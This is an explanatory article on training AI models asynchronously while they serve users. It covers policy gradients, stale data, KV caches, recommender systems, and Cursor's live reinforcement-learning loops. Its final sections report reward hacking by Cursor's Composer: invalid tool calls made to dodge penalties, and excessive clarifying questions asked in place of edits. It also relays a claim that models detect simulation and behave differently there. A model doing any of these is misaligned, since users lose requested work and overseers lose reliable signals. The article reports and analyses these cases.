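# Asynchronous training of AI agents that keep serving users

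## How a model can be trained while it is in use

Developers train most AI models by adjusting their weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's output), then test and release them and leave the weights unchanged until the next release. In other systems, one set of machines answers users with the current weights while another trains on what those users did, and the operator copies the new weights across without interrupting the service. Engineers call this asynchronous because neither set of machines waits for the other. It is used in recommender systems, coding assistants and experimental personal agents, which are models that run commands and use software on someone's behalf.

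Most providers still keep a model's weights fixed while it is in use. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an article from the company behind the code editor Cursor, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs, and release a new, separately named model every few months. Serving software, which runs a model to answer requests, also developed on the assumption that the weights stay fixed. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced vLLM, one of the standard serving programs, and treated the weights as the part of a server's memory that never changes.

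Earlier training software mostly assumed that data would come in batches on the training server, with no live user attached. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different setup for a personal agent that learns from its own use. Four programs run independently: one answers requests, one hosts the environment in which the agent acts (for a personal agent, the user's device), one scores the agent's actions, and one trains the model. If the agent edits a file and the user replies that it should have checked the file first, the serving program treats the reply as an ordinary request and handles it at once. Meanwhile, the scoring program uses the same reply to judge the edit, and the training program works through edits that already have scores. New weights go to the serving program at "well-defined boundaries", so that nobody waits for training.

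### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Engineers also use "asynchronous" for a method that runs entirely inside a training cluster, where some processors generate practice answers while others update the weights. The prompts come from a dataset, often of mathematics or programming problems. A program checks the answers, and users don't see them.

The motive for asynchronous training is speed. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes up 50 to 80 percent of the time in a training step. Answers also vary greatly in length, with the longest one percent more than ten times as long as the median. If training has to wait for the last answer in a batch, most of the hardware sits idle. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed this wait by generating answers continuously and starting training whenever enough of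 them were finished.

In a live service, people use one version of the model while the next is trained on data from their behaviour. If a training run goes wrong in a cluster, the engineers go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and nobody outside notices. A bad update to a live service reaches users and also affects the data that the next update will learn from. Both kinds of training can still use much of the same software. Wang and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL on an existing asynchronous training framework and use it for both personal agents and practice environments in the cloud.

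Most measurements of how old data affects learning come from clusters. Mathematically, they should also apply to live services, where training involves the same mismatch between old data and new weights, but they don't measure how users react.

### The policy gradient

The language-model systems in both groups learn by reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a number called the reward records how well it went, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The model is called a policy, which means a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one recorded run on a task, with the model's outputs and the results of its actions. The reward can be very simple. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo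 and colleagues, 2025), a training-cluster study, used a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, with a small penalty for answers close to the length limit.

The policy gradient turns such rewards into a change of weights. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common, it is

$$\hat{g} = \text{average over the data of}\;\big[\,A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

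Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The factor A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected in that situation. The update raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

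The formula has a condition built into it, and a single choice is enough to show where. The expected reward of a policy is the sum, over all actions, of π(a) times the reward R(a). Because ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, the gradient of that sum is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

The trainer can't sum over every possible action, so it averages over a sample. If the sample comes from the current policy π, each action a appears with frequency π(a), so a plain average weights it by π(a) without the trainer having to compute that factor. Actions sampled from an older policy appear with that policy's frequencies, so a plain average no longer estimates the right gradient.

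Data are on-policy if they come from the version of the model now in training, and off-policy otherwise. A single update therefore makes existing on-policy data off-policy. Jackson and colleagues conclude that to get fresh on-policy data for a live product, they have to give the new model to users and see how it behaves.

### Making use of older data

A standard correction is to weight each recorded token by its importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. In a thousand visits to the same situation, the old policy would have chosen the token about 200 times and the current one about 300 times. Counting each of the 200 recorded cases 1.5 times makes up the difference.

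The correction works on average but can be very noisy. A token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.3 has a ratio of 30, so one sample of it counts as much as thirty samples of tokens whose probability did not change. The noise is worse for long answers if the trainer corrects each answer as a whole, because an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a thousand-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the answer's ratio is about 21,000.

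Trainers therefore truncate the ratio, replacing any value above a ceiling with the ceiling. Piché and colleagues set the ceiling at 5, which would reduce the 30 to 5 and leave the 1.5 unchanged. Truncation introduces some bias. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) showed that with truncated ratios, the system's estimates of future reward converge to those of a policy between the old one and the current one.

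Schulman and colleagues started from a related problem. They wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of data, and found that doing so with the plain formula often produced "destructively large policy updates". Their method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, scores each recorded action with

$$\min\big(rA,\;\text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where r is the importance ratio and clip forces it into a narrow band. With ε at 0.2 the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so the token above, with its ratio of 1.5, has a clipped ratio of 1.2.

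The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. If the token turned out well, with A = 1, the minimum of 1.5 and 1.2 is 1.2. This is a constant, so raising the token's probability further has no benefit, and the token stops influencing the update. If the token turned out badly, with A = −1, the minimum of −1.5 and −1.2 is −1.5, which still varies with the weights, so training continues to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore prevents training from moving a probability further in a direction it has already moved far enough, but still allows training to reverse the change. Truncation is milder because a token above the ceiling still influences the update, but less strongly.

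Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. The second average was negative because the unrestrained version did far worse than random on one task. Loosening the clipping to 0.3 gave 0.70 and tightening it to 0.1 gave 0.76, so the exact setting mattered much less than whether clipping was used.

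None of this makes old data equivalent to new data. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), another training-cluster study, describes importance ratios as only a partial correction. A token's ratio adjusts for how likely the current policy is to choose that token after the preceding text, compared with the old policy. It doesn't adjust for the preceding text itself, which the old policy wrote and the current policy might seldom produce.

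### One request, four versions

Each weight update gets a version number. The staleness, or lag, of a piece of data is the number of updates between the version that produced it and the version being trained on it. The usual safeguard, as Hu and colleagues state it, is that staleness must not exceed a chosen limit K. In the system that Fu and colleagues built, a limit of 0 gives ordinary synchronous training.

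Reported lags are not always comparable because papers measure them in different units. Piché and colleagues count optimizer steps, each a single update to the weights, while Fu and colleagues count training steps, which can each contain several optimizer steps. A lag of 8 may therefore represent considerably more weight updates in Fu and colleagues' system than in Piché and colleagues'.

A made-up request to a coding agent shows how the number builds up:

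- A user asks for a fix to a failing test while version 7 is serving. Version 7 writes the answer, and the server records the probability it gave to each token, because the importance ratio will need those figures later.
- The answer is long. Before it is finished, the trainer completes version 8 from other people's data. New requests go to version 8, while this answer continues under version 7.
- The user reads the answer, runs the tests and replies that one still fails. The scoring program gives the answer a low reward, and the record joins a queue. Version 9 comes out in the meantime.
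- The trainer, now holding version 9, takes the record from the queue and uses it in the update that produces version 10.

Version 9 is training on data from version 7, so the staleness is 2. Version 10 is the first version that can have learned from the complaint, and the user may have left by the time it is in service.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a training-cluster study, splits total staleness into what builds up during generation and what builds up while finished rollouts wait for the trainer. In the example, each contributes one version. When the study's system ran without filtering out old rollouts, persistent backlogs were associated with more staleness from waiting. A live service also has to wait for a person to react, which may take seconds or a weekend, and faster hardware doesn't shorten that wait.

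### The KV cache

New weights also cause trouble inside the server, because its memory holds results computed with the old ones. A language model writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires information from all the earlier ones. In every attention layer, each earlier token has two lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much that token counts, and the value is what it contributes. Neither changes as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. For one model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues calculate that the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for a single request of 2,048 tokens.

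They write the computation as

$$k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i$$

where x is the layer's input for token i and the two matrices W are part of the model's weights. Change the matrices and the correct key for the same word changes too. A layer whose own matrices stay as they were can still be affected, since its input comes from the layers below it. After an update, then, the cache for an unfinished conversation contains what the previous version would have computed.

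*KVShareArena* (2026), a study of reusing caches across models, points out that when models differ only in their weights, the stored arrays are guaranteed to match in shape but not in content. A server can therefore keep reading old entries with new weights, without raising an error, and produce fluent text that neither version of the model would have written alone.

Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, measured the damage from reusing old caches on two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which they kept updating through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. They note that existing serving systems identify a reusable cache by its text and adapter, and so cannot distinguish between versions of the same adapter. The outputs generally drifted further from the correct ones as the gap between versions grew, and reusing an old cache could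 wipe out most of the update's gains. Still, plain reuse passed their quality checks in 37 of 72 kinds of update. Recomputing some of the layers was enough in another 18, and the remaining 17 needed every affected layer recomputed.

When new weights arrive in the middle of an answer, training clusters handle the change in several ways. Fu and colleagues discard the cache computed with the old weights and rebuild it with the new ones. Piché and colleagues keep the old cache and accept a small mismatch with the new weights. Hu and colleagues let the model version that began the answer finish it.

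### From video games to language models

Most of these ideas come from research on game-playing programs. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C, in which many copies of a learner ran in parallel on one ordinary multi-core processor. Each copy played its own game and updated a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. An earlier system, Gorila, had needed 130 machines for something similar. A3C beat the best previous results on Atari games in half the training time, without a graphics processor.

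In A3C, every worker both played and computed updates. Two years later, Espeholt and colleagues separated the two jobs in IMPALA. Its "actors" only played, sending complete records to a central "learner" and fetching the latest weights before each new stretch of play. By the time a record reached the learner, the learner's policy could be several updates ahead of the one that had produced the record. IMPALA corrected for this gap, called "policy-lag", with truncated importance ratios. It processed 250,000 game frames per second, more than 30 times the rate of single-machine A3C.

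Researchers were late to apply the method to language models. When Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues used it for training on human preferences in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), they knew of no published asynchronous work in that field. They separated generation from training partly because serving software generated text 12 times faster than a popular training library with a model of 7 billion weights. They ran the two jobs on separate processors and trained on answers from the previous version of the model. A chatbot of 8 billion weights finished training about 40 percent sooner than in a synchronous run and was just as good, although results generally got worse as the data became more off-policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that recent results with language models tend to fall slightly outside what the theoretical proofs cover.

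In all this work the actors played games or answered practice questions. In a live service they work for paying customers, and the operator has to decide what users notice during an update, how old the training data may become, and who checks the new weights before release. These decisions conflict. If the operator tests every new version for a day before releasing it, users spend that day producing data with the old version. The trainer can then either continue on increasingly stale data or stop, which slows learning. If every open conversation finishes under the version that started it, users don't see the model's behaviour change halfway through a task, but the records from those conversations are older when they reach the trainer.

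## Recommender systems that retrain while serving: Monolith and Ekko

Companies were retraining recommender systems on live data years before they tried it with chatbots. These systems choose which videos, products or advertisements to show, and they need frequent updates because a model trained last night has no information about a video posted this morning. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Both systems update models while people are using them, although some of the experiments ran on recorded data or test machines.

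Most of a recommender model is a lookup table. Each user and item has a row of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts to reflect the user's interests or the item's appeal. A much smaller neural network combines the relevant rows and outputs, for example, the probability of a click. Each prediction uses only a tiny fraction of the table's rows but all of the network's weights, which are therefore called dense.

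### Monolith's two copies of the model

Monolith keeps the training copy and the serving copy of a model on separate groups of machines, called parameter servers. A program called a joiner creates training examples by matching each user action to the information the model used to make the recommendation. People may buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner moves information that has waited a long time from memory to disk.

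New weights then have to reach the serving copy while it is in use. A production model usually takes up several terabytes, so sending all of it would strain the network. It would also double the memory a server needs, because the old copy has to keep working while the new one arrives. Monolith instead keeps a list of the rows that training has changed since the last transfer and sends only those, about once a minute. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 changed rows of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes.

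Monolith copies the dense weights to the serving servers only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Training changes all of them continually, so each copy has to include the full set, but they change much more slowly than the rows. The serving model therefore combines rows that are a minute old with dense weights that may be a day old, a mixture that never existed on the training servers. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from this.

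Monolith's developers had also expected to need frequent snapshots of the training servers, but were surprised to find almost no loss of quality with daily ones. A server that fails loses all updates since the last snapshot. If a model is spread over 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01 percent chance of failing on any day, one server will fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, each failure erases a day's feedback from 15,000 users and a day's changes to about a thousandth of the dense weights.

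### Update intervals and accuracy

To test how often the serving copy needs new weights, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and divided the last two into slices. The model predicted the clicks in each slice before training on it, as it would in a live service. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is 50 percent for random guessing.

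| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Most of the gain came from updating the model at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. The experiment tested no interval shorter than 30 minutes, so it provides little evidence about the one-minute updates that ByteDance uses in production.

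The effect was far larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. On each of seven days, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 percent over batch training, in which the model learns from stored data. Liu and colleagues don't report how old the batch-trained model was. The result is strong evidence for learning from live data, but it can't show how much of the gain depended on updating every minute.

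### Ekko's updates in seconds

The usual procedure at the time was to save a checkpoint, test it, and send it to every data centre, which could take from minutes to hours. Ekko skips these steps and sends each model change straight to the servers that answer users.

Ekko divides each model into pieces called shards, and servers fetch changes from one another rather than from a central sender. A server first requests the version numbers of the shards that have recently changed on another server. If its copy of a shard is behind, it sends a summary of the updates it already has, and the other server returns only the newer values. If a value has changed fifty times since the last exchange, the other server sends only the latest version. In each data centre, one server per shard fetches changes from other data centres and the rest copy from it, which keeps most of the traffic off the slower long-distance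 links.

Sima and colleagues first tested Ekko on 30 machines arranged as ten small data centres. Updates reached every machine in 2.6 seconds on average, whereas sending the whole 113-gigabyte model to the other nine centres would have taken more than 29 minutes. In production, Ekko ran on 4,600 servers in six data centres and served more than a billion people a day, with an average update delay of 2.4 seconds.

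When the network is congested, some changes have to wait. Ekko gives each one a priority:

$$p = (p_g + p_u)\,p_m$$

The first term, p_g, is the size of the gradient that produced the change, divided by the average for recent changes so that different models can be compared. The second, p_u, is higher for newly created parameters, since the system can't recommend a new video until its row arrives. The multiplier p_m is the model's share of all requests. A new video's row in a busy model is therefore sent before a small correction to an old row in a model that few people use.

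In a live test, Sima and colleagues cut the bandwidth for updates by 92 percent and gave precedence to the one percent of changes with the highest priority. Important changes still arrived quickly. In a comparison group that did not prioritize changes, the number of recommended videos less than an hour old fell by 2.32 percent.

They also measured how faster updates affected the service. For 15 days, two copies of a video-ranking model each handled one percent of traffic, and one learned from data held back for 20 minutes. The model with the fresher data recommended 3.82 percent more new videos, as a share of all its recommendations, and people spent 1.68 percent longer browsing. The test shows the effect of a 20-minute delay, but not whether a two-second delay is better than a two-minute one. It also measured only behaviour, and longer browsing is indirect evidence that people liked the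 recommendations better.

### Detecting and reversing a bad update

Because Ekko doesn't test updates before release, it has to catch bad ones afterwards. A batch of data collected over a few seconds can be unrepresentative enough to make the model worse. For each live model, Ekko runs a baseline model that handles less than one percent of traffic. The baseline's training is several minutes behind the live model's. A monitoring program compares the two on measures of service quality, such as watch time, and classifies the live model as corrupted only when the evidence is clear. It then redirects requests to a healthy model and starts a rollback.

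The rollback uses "witness servers", which receive the same updates as the others but hold recent ones in a log instead of applying them. Their copy stays at a state the monitoring program has already judged healthy. To reverse the damage, they find the values changed since then and write the old ones back under new version numbers, so that the other servers treat them as the latest.

Undoing one minute of updates took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds to reload the whole model. The 6.4 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem, during which users receive the bad model's recommendations. The method is also better suited to sudden damage than to slow decline, because if a model gets worse over several weeks, a baseline that is only minutes behind will get worse with it.

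### Systems since 2022

Meta made a similar change more gradually. Its *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that updates took three to six hours to reach users in 2021 and about a minute by 2025. Like ByteDance, Meta found that many recommendation models work well with a mixture of old and new weights. It also began sending partial updates that could be limited to the most important 10 percent of parameters, a method Matam, Ramezani and colleagues described in *QuickUpdate* (2024).

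Meta lets the owners of each model choose how much testing to skip to get updates out faster. With the slowest option, Meta tests an update for tens of minutes, sends it to 10 percent of the servers and monitors it for another 15 minutes before continuing the rollout. A faster option allows a few minutes of light testing. With the fastest, Meta makes only basic checks, sends the update immediately and relies on quick detection and rollback, as Ekko does. Meta justifies this by assuming that failures are rare and that their harm is smaller than the benefit of fresher models. It uses the slowest option when replacing a full model, because the model's structure may have changed.

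Partial updates save less when a large part of the table changes. Even in a Tencent model with unusually many updates, only 4.3 percent of parameters changed in ten minutes. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of embeddings changed in ten minutes in a ByteDance system (*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, 2025). They calculate that sending 10 percent of a 200-terabyte table over a standard data-centre link takes more than 26 minutes, so the next update would be due long before the previous one arrived.

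Yu and colleagues moved some of the training onto the serving machines, whose processors were never more than about 20 percent busy. Each machine trains a small LoRA adapter on recent requests, and every hour a full update from the training cluster corrects any drift. This method was 0.04 to 0.24 percent more accurate than sending partial updates. It also gives up some of the protection that separate machines provide. Training more than doubled the response time of the slowest one percent of requests until Yu and colleagues assigned training and serving to different parts of the processor.

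Other recent systems have kept training and serving separate. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes sending changed rows to the serving machines in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes preparing and testing a new version away from live traffic, then switching requests over to it. An earlier method loaded new versions directly onto the serving machines, which made the slowest responses two to three times slower during updates.

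Some of the newest recommenders are built more like language models and generate codes for items one after another. Two of them, described in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) and *Gryphon-v2* (2026), receive new weights every ten minutes. Each Gryphon-v2 update takes tens of minutes to complete, so the model in use lags behind events by more than ten minutes, though typically by less than an hour.

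### Differences from an agent

Most of this training is supervised learning. The model predicts whether a person will click, and training moves the prediction towards what the person did. Old data cause less trouble here than in policy gradient training. A click is evidence about that person and that video whichever version of the model selected the video, so the trainer needs no importance ratio to learn from it. Old clicks become less useful mainly because interests change. The older version still affects what the trainer can learn, because people can only click on videos the system showed them.

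An agent's output is much broader than a recommender's. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens and change several files before the user reacts, and a complaint that a test still fails doesn't identify the faulty edit. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm, since people can scroll past a bad recommendation but may not be able to recover a deleted file. Sending only the changed rows also works poorly for a language model, because it uses most of its weights for every token, so engineers have had to find other ways to compress its updates.

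Some commercial services outside language models use reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviewed documented deployments and found that companies generally confine it to one component of a larger system. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, it estimates the long-term value of sending a driver to an area, while a conventional program still assigns the drivers. At Meta, it tunes a couple of dozen numbers in an existing rule for bidding on advertisements. Meta trained that system entirely on recorded data, because a slightly worse bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. The system improved the main performance measure by 0.17 and 0.16 percent in two live tests.

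Facebook's notification system comes closer to learning continuously from its own behaviour. A learned policy decides whether to send or drop each notification, and the company retrains it every day on the results. The first version learned only from decisions made by the system it replaced, and did about as well in live tests. Its results improved as more of the training data came from its own decisions, as the theory of on-policy data would predict. Rawat doesn't report how much of the improvement came from this change rather than from having more data.

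YouTube tested the importance ratio directly in a live system. Its learned policy picked candidate videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model decided which of them to show. The policy trained continuously on data less than a day old, which recorded choices made by earlier and parallel recommenders. YouTube did not have the exact probabilities behind those choices, so it trained a second output of the network to estimate them.

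Correcting for the source of the data nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the previous system's top choices. Watch time didn't change significantly, although people watched 0.53 percent more videos. YouTube later tested raising the cap on the ratio from its normal value of about 20 to about 148, and watch time fell by 0.52 percent. With the higher cap, a few rare choices that happened to turn out well could dominate an update. The most successful change to the algorithm that Rawat lists from these experiments was adapting it to recommend several videos at once, which raised watch time by 0.85 percent.

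The best cap depends on how the trainer calculates the ratio. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a cap of only 0.5 gave the best balance for a ratio that multiplies ten factors. In the same experiments, a model trained without correction better reproduced the old system's most successful choices but scored worse on estimates of how well its own choices would do.

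## Cursor's Tab and Composer: new checkpoints from live users every few hours

Language models can also learn from live use, though more slowly than recommenders. The best-documented case is the code-editor company Cursor, which in September 2025 described how it trains Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In March 2026 it described a similar process for Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands on request. In both cases, programmers' daily work with one checkpoint produces the data for training the next.

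### Tab and the 25 percent threshold

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction as a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and even a perfect model would make some, because the code so far often doesn't reveal what its author will do next. The editor should show nothing in those cases.

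A separate filter can remove some bad suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used one, a simple statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained the model to decide when to show nothing.

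In Jackson and colleagues' simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is above zero exactly when p is above 25 percent. Showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing at p = 0.4, where the expected reward is 0.15, but worse at p = 0.2, where it is −0.05. The same method works for any threshold t, because a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives an expected reward of p − t.

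Training makes the model more likely to suggest an edit in situations where the average reward for suggesting has been positive, and less likely where it has been negative, so the model never has to output p. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more edits there.

### Why Tab's training data must come from users

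Unlike a recommender, Tab needs users' reactions to what its current version suggests, but the logs contain only reactions to earlier versions' suggestions. Suppose an update makes the model propose renaming a variable where the old version would have deleted a line. No user has accepted or rejected the new name yet, and reweighting the logged reactions with an importance ratio can't make up for that, because the old version almost never suggested the rename.

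The logs contain even less about the times when the editor showed nothing. The reward was 0, and nobody knows whether the user would have welcomed a suggestion. The method therefore depends on some randomness in the model's choices, so that the model sometimes shows users an edit they may not want in situations where it would usually show nothing.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. If requests arrive evenly through the day, 25 to 33 million come in during that time.

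The resulting model became the default in Cursor. It made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while users were interrupted by far fewer suggestions they didn't want. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept about 25 and reject 54, down from 75. The result shows that training produced the behavior the reward was designed to encourage, but not whether the accepted code was any better.

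### Composer's five-hour loop

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a software project and a program checks the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains why Cursor wanted to add live training. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to reproduce the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes the plan and judges the result. Using a model to imitate users adds errors of its own.

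Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward, so it behaves differently in training than it does with customers.

Each cycle of the live loop has five steps:

1. People use the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
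2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards. Cassano describes looking for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the model's weights from these rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new checkpoint replaces the old one for people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

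The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. The old checkpoint keeps answering users until the new one is ready to replace it, so a complaint made at nine in the morning can't affect answers until that afternoon.

The trainer, however, does wait. Cassano says the live loop is fully on-policy, so the processors sit idle for long periods. Composer 2's main training run, which used simulated tasks in clusters, was asynchronous.

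Jackson and colleagues prefer fresh data in the live loop because the rewards are already noisy. Old data would add to the difficulty and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Much of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each user's request. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that in a simulation, the trainer can have the model try a task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was feasible and the model did something wrong in the other four. When the only attempt at a live request goes badly, the model may have chosen badly or the task may have been beyond it, so the trainer has to average over a very large number of requests.

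Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first, because a failed attempt in the live loop wastes a customer's time and not just computing time. Cassano says that live training, which Dzhulgakov calls the "cherry on top", can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

The length of the cycle also depends on how long users take to react. Most interactions with Composer were short enough for Cursor to get feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano says Cursor was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again because feedback would take longer to arrive.

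### The release gate and the live test

Step 4 is a release gate, meaning tests that a checkpoint must pass before users receive it. Ekko had none. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, Cursor built an internal benchmark for the first Composer from its own code and development work. In practice, Cursor wanted a checkpoint that its own developers would choose to use every day. Such a benchmark should resemble professional programming more closely than puzzles do, but it reflects one company's habits.

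Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a decline counts as significant, or whether Cursor also compares new checkpoints with a fixed older one. Both details matter because a release every five hours adds up to about 140 a month. If each checkpoint scored 0.05 points lower than the last, comparing consecutive checkpoints wouldn't reveal the loss, but the total decline over the month would be about 7 points.

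Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to separate groups of users. Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, error bars or the test's duration, or say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

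The sample was probably large enough for the result to be statistically significant. If users kept about half of all edits, detecting a relative increase of 2.28 percent would take about 15,000 independent edits in each group, and Cursor has far more traffic than that. The results are harder to interpret. New weights don't make each token faster to compute, so the lower latency probably came from shorter outputs or fewer tool calls. That could mean that the model did less unnecessary work, or that it checked its work less. Users can also keep an edit because they haven't noticed a bug in it.

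A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out a related problem with rewarding acceptance. People accept some suggestions because they are correct and others because they aren't worth the effort of fixing. Training on both favours code that is just good enough to leave alone. Another commenter suggested tracking the code for longer, to see whether it passes review, is still running two months later and causes any failures, but that evidence would arrive too late for a training loop that finishes in five hours.

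Jackson and colleagues also report no safety tests, such as checks on whether new checkpoints were more likely to delete files without permission or write insecure code. CursorBench and the other test suites might cover some of this, but the article describes them only as a way to catch regressions.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured. Cursor found two cases in Composer, and in both, the model avoided penalties by not doing the work.

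One involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for those tasks.

The policy gradient can produce broken calls without any plan, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail, and each failure lowers the probability of the actions that led to it. Broken calls were left out of the training data, so they weren't penalised in this way. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, what the genuine attempts lose goes to the alternatives, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

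In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has a 40 percent chance of being good, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question has the higher expected reward.

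Cursor had deliberately used the same arithmetic in Tab, where a reward of 0 for showing no suggestion is reasonable because the programmer just keeps typing. When someone asks an agent to change a file and it responds with a question, the file is still unchanged. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share, though it hasn't published the new formula.

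### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how the data is collected or the reward is calculated. But they argue that the hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and complain if it isn't, so Jackson and colleagues describe each attempted hack as "essentially" a "bug report".

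The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it didn't. When Composer produced a broken tool call, the user might well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Engineers noticed the excessive questions because they were monitoring the editing rate, and the article doesn't mention complaints from users. Both problems also got past the release gate and reached production. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people the problems affected or for how long.

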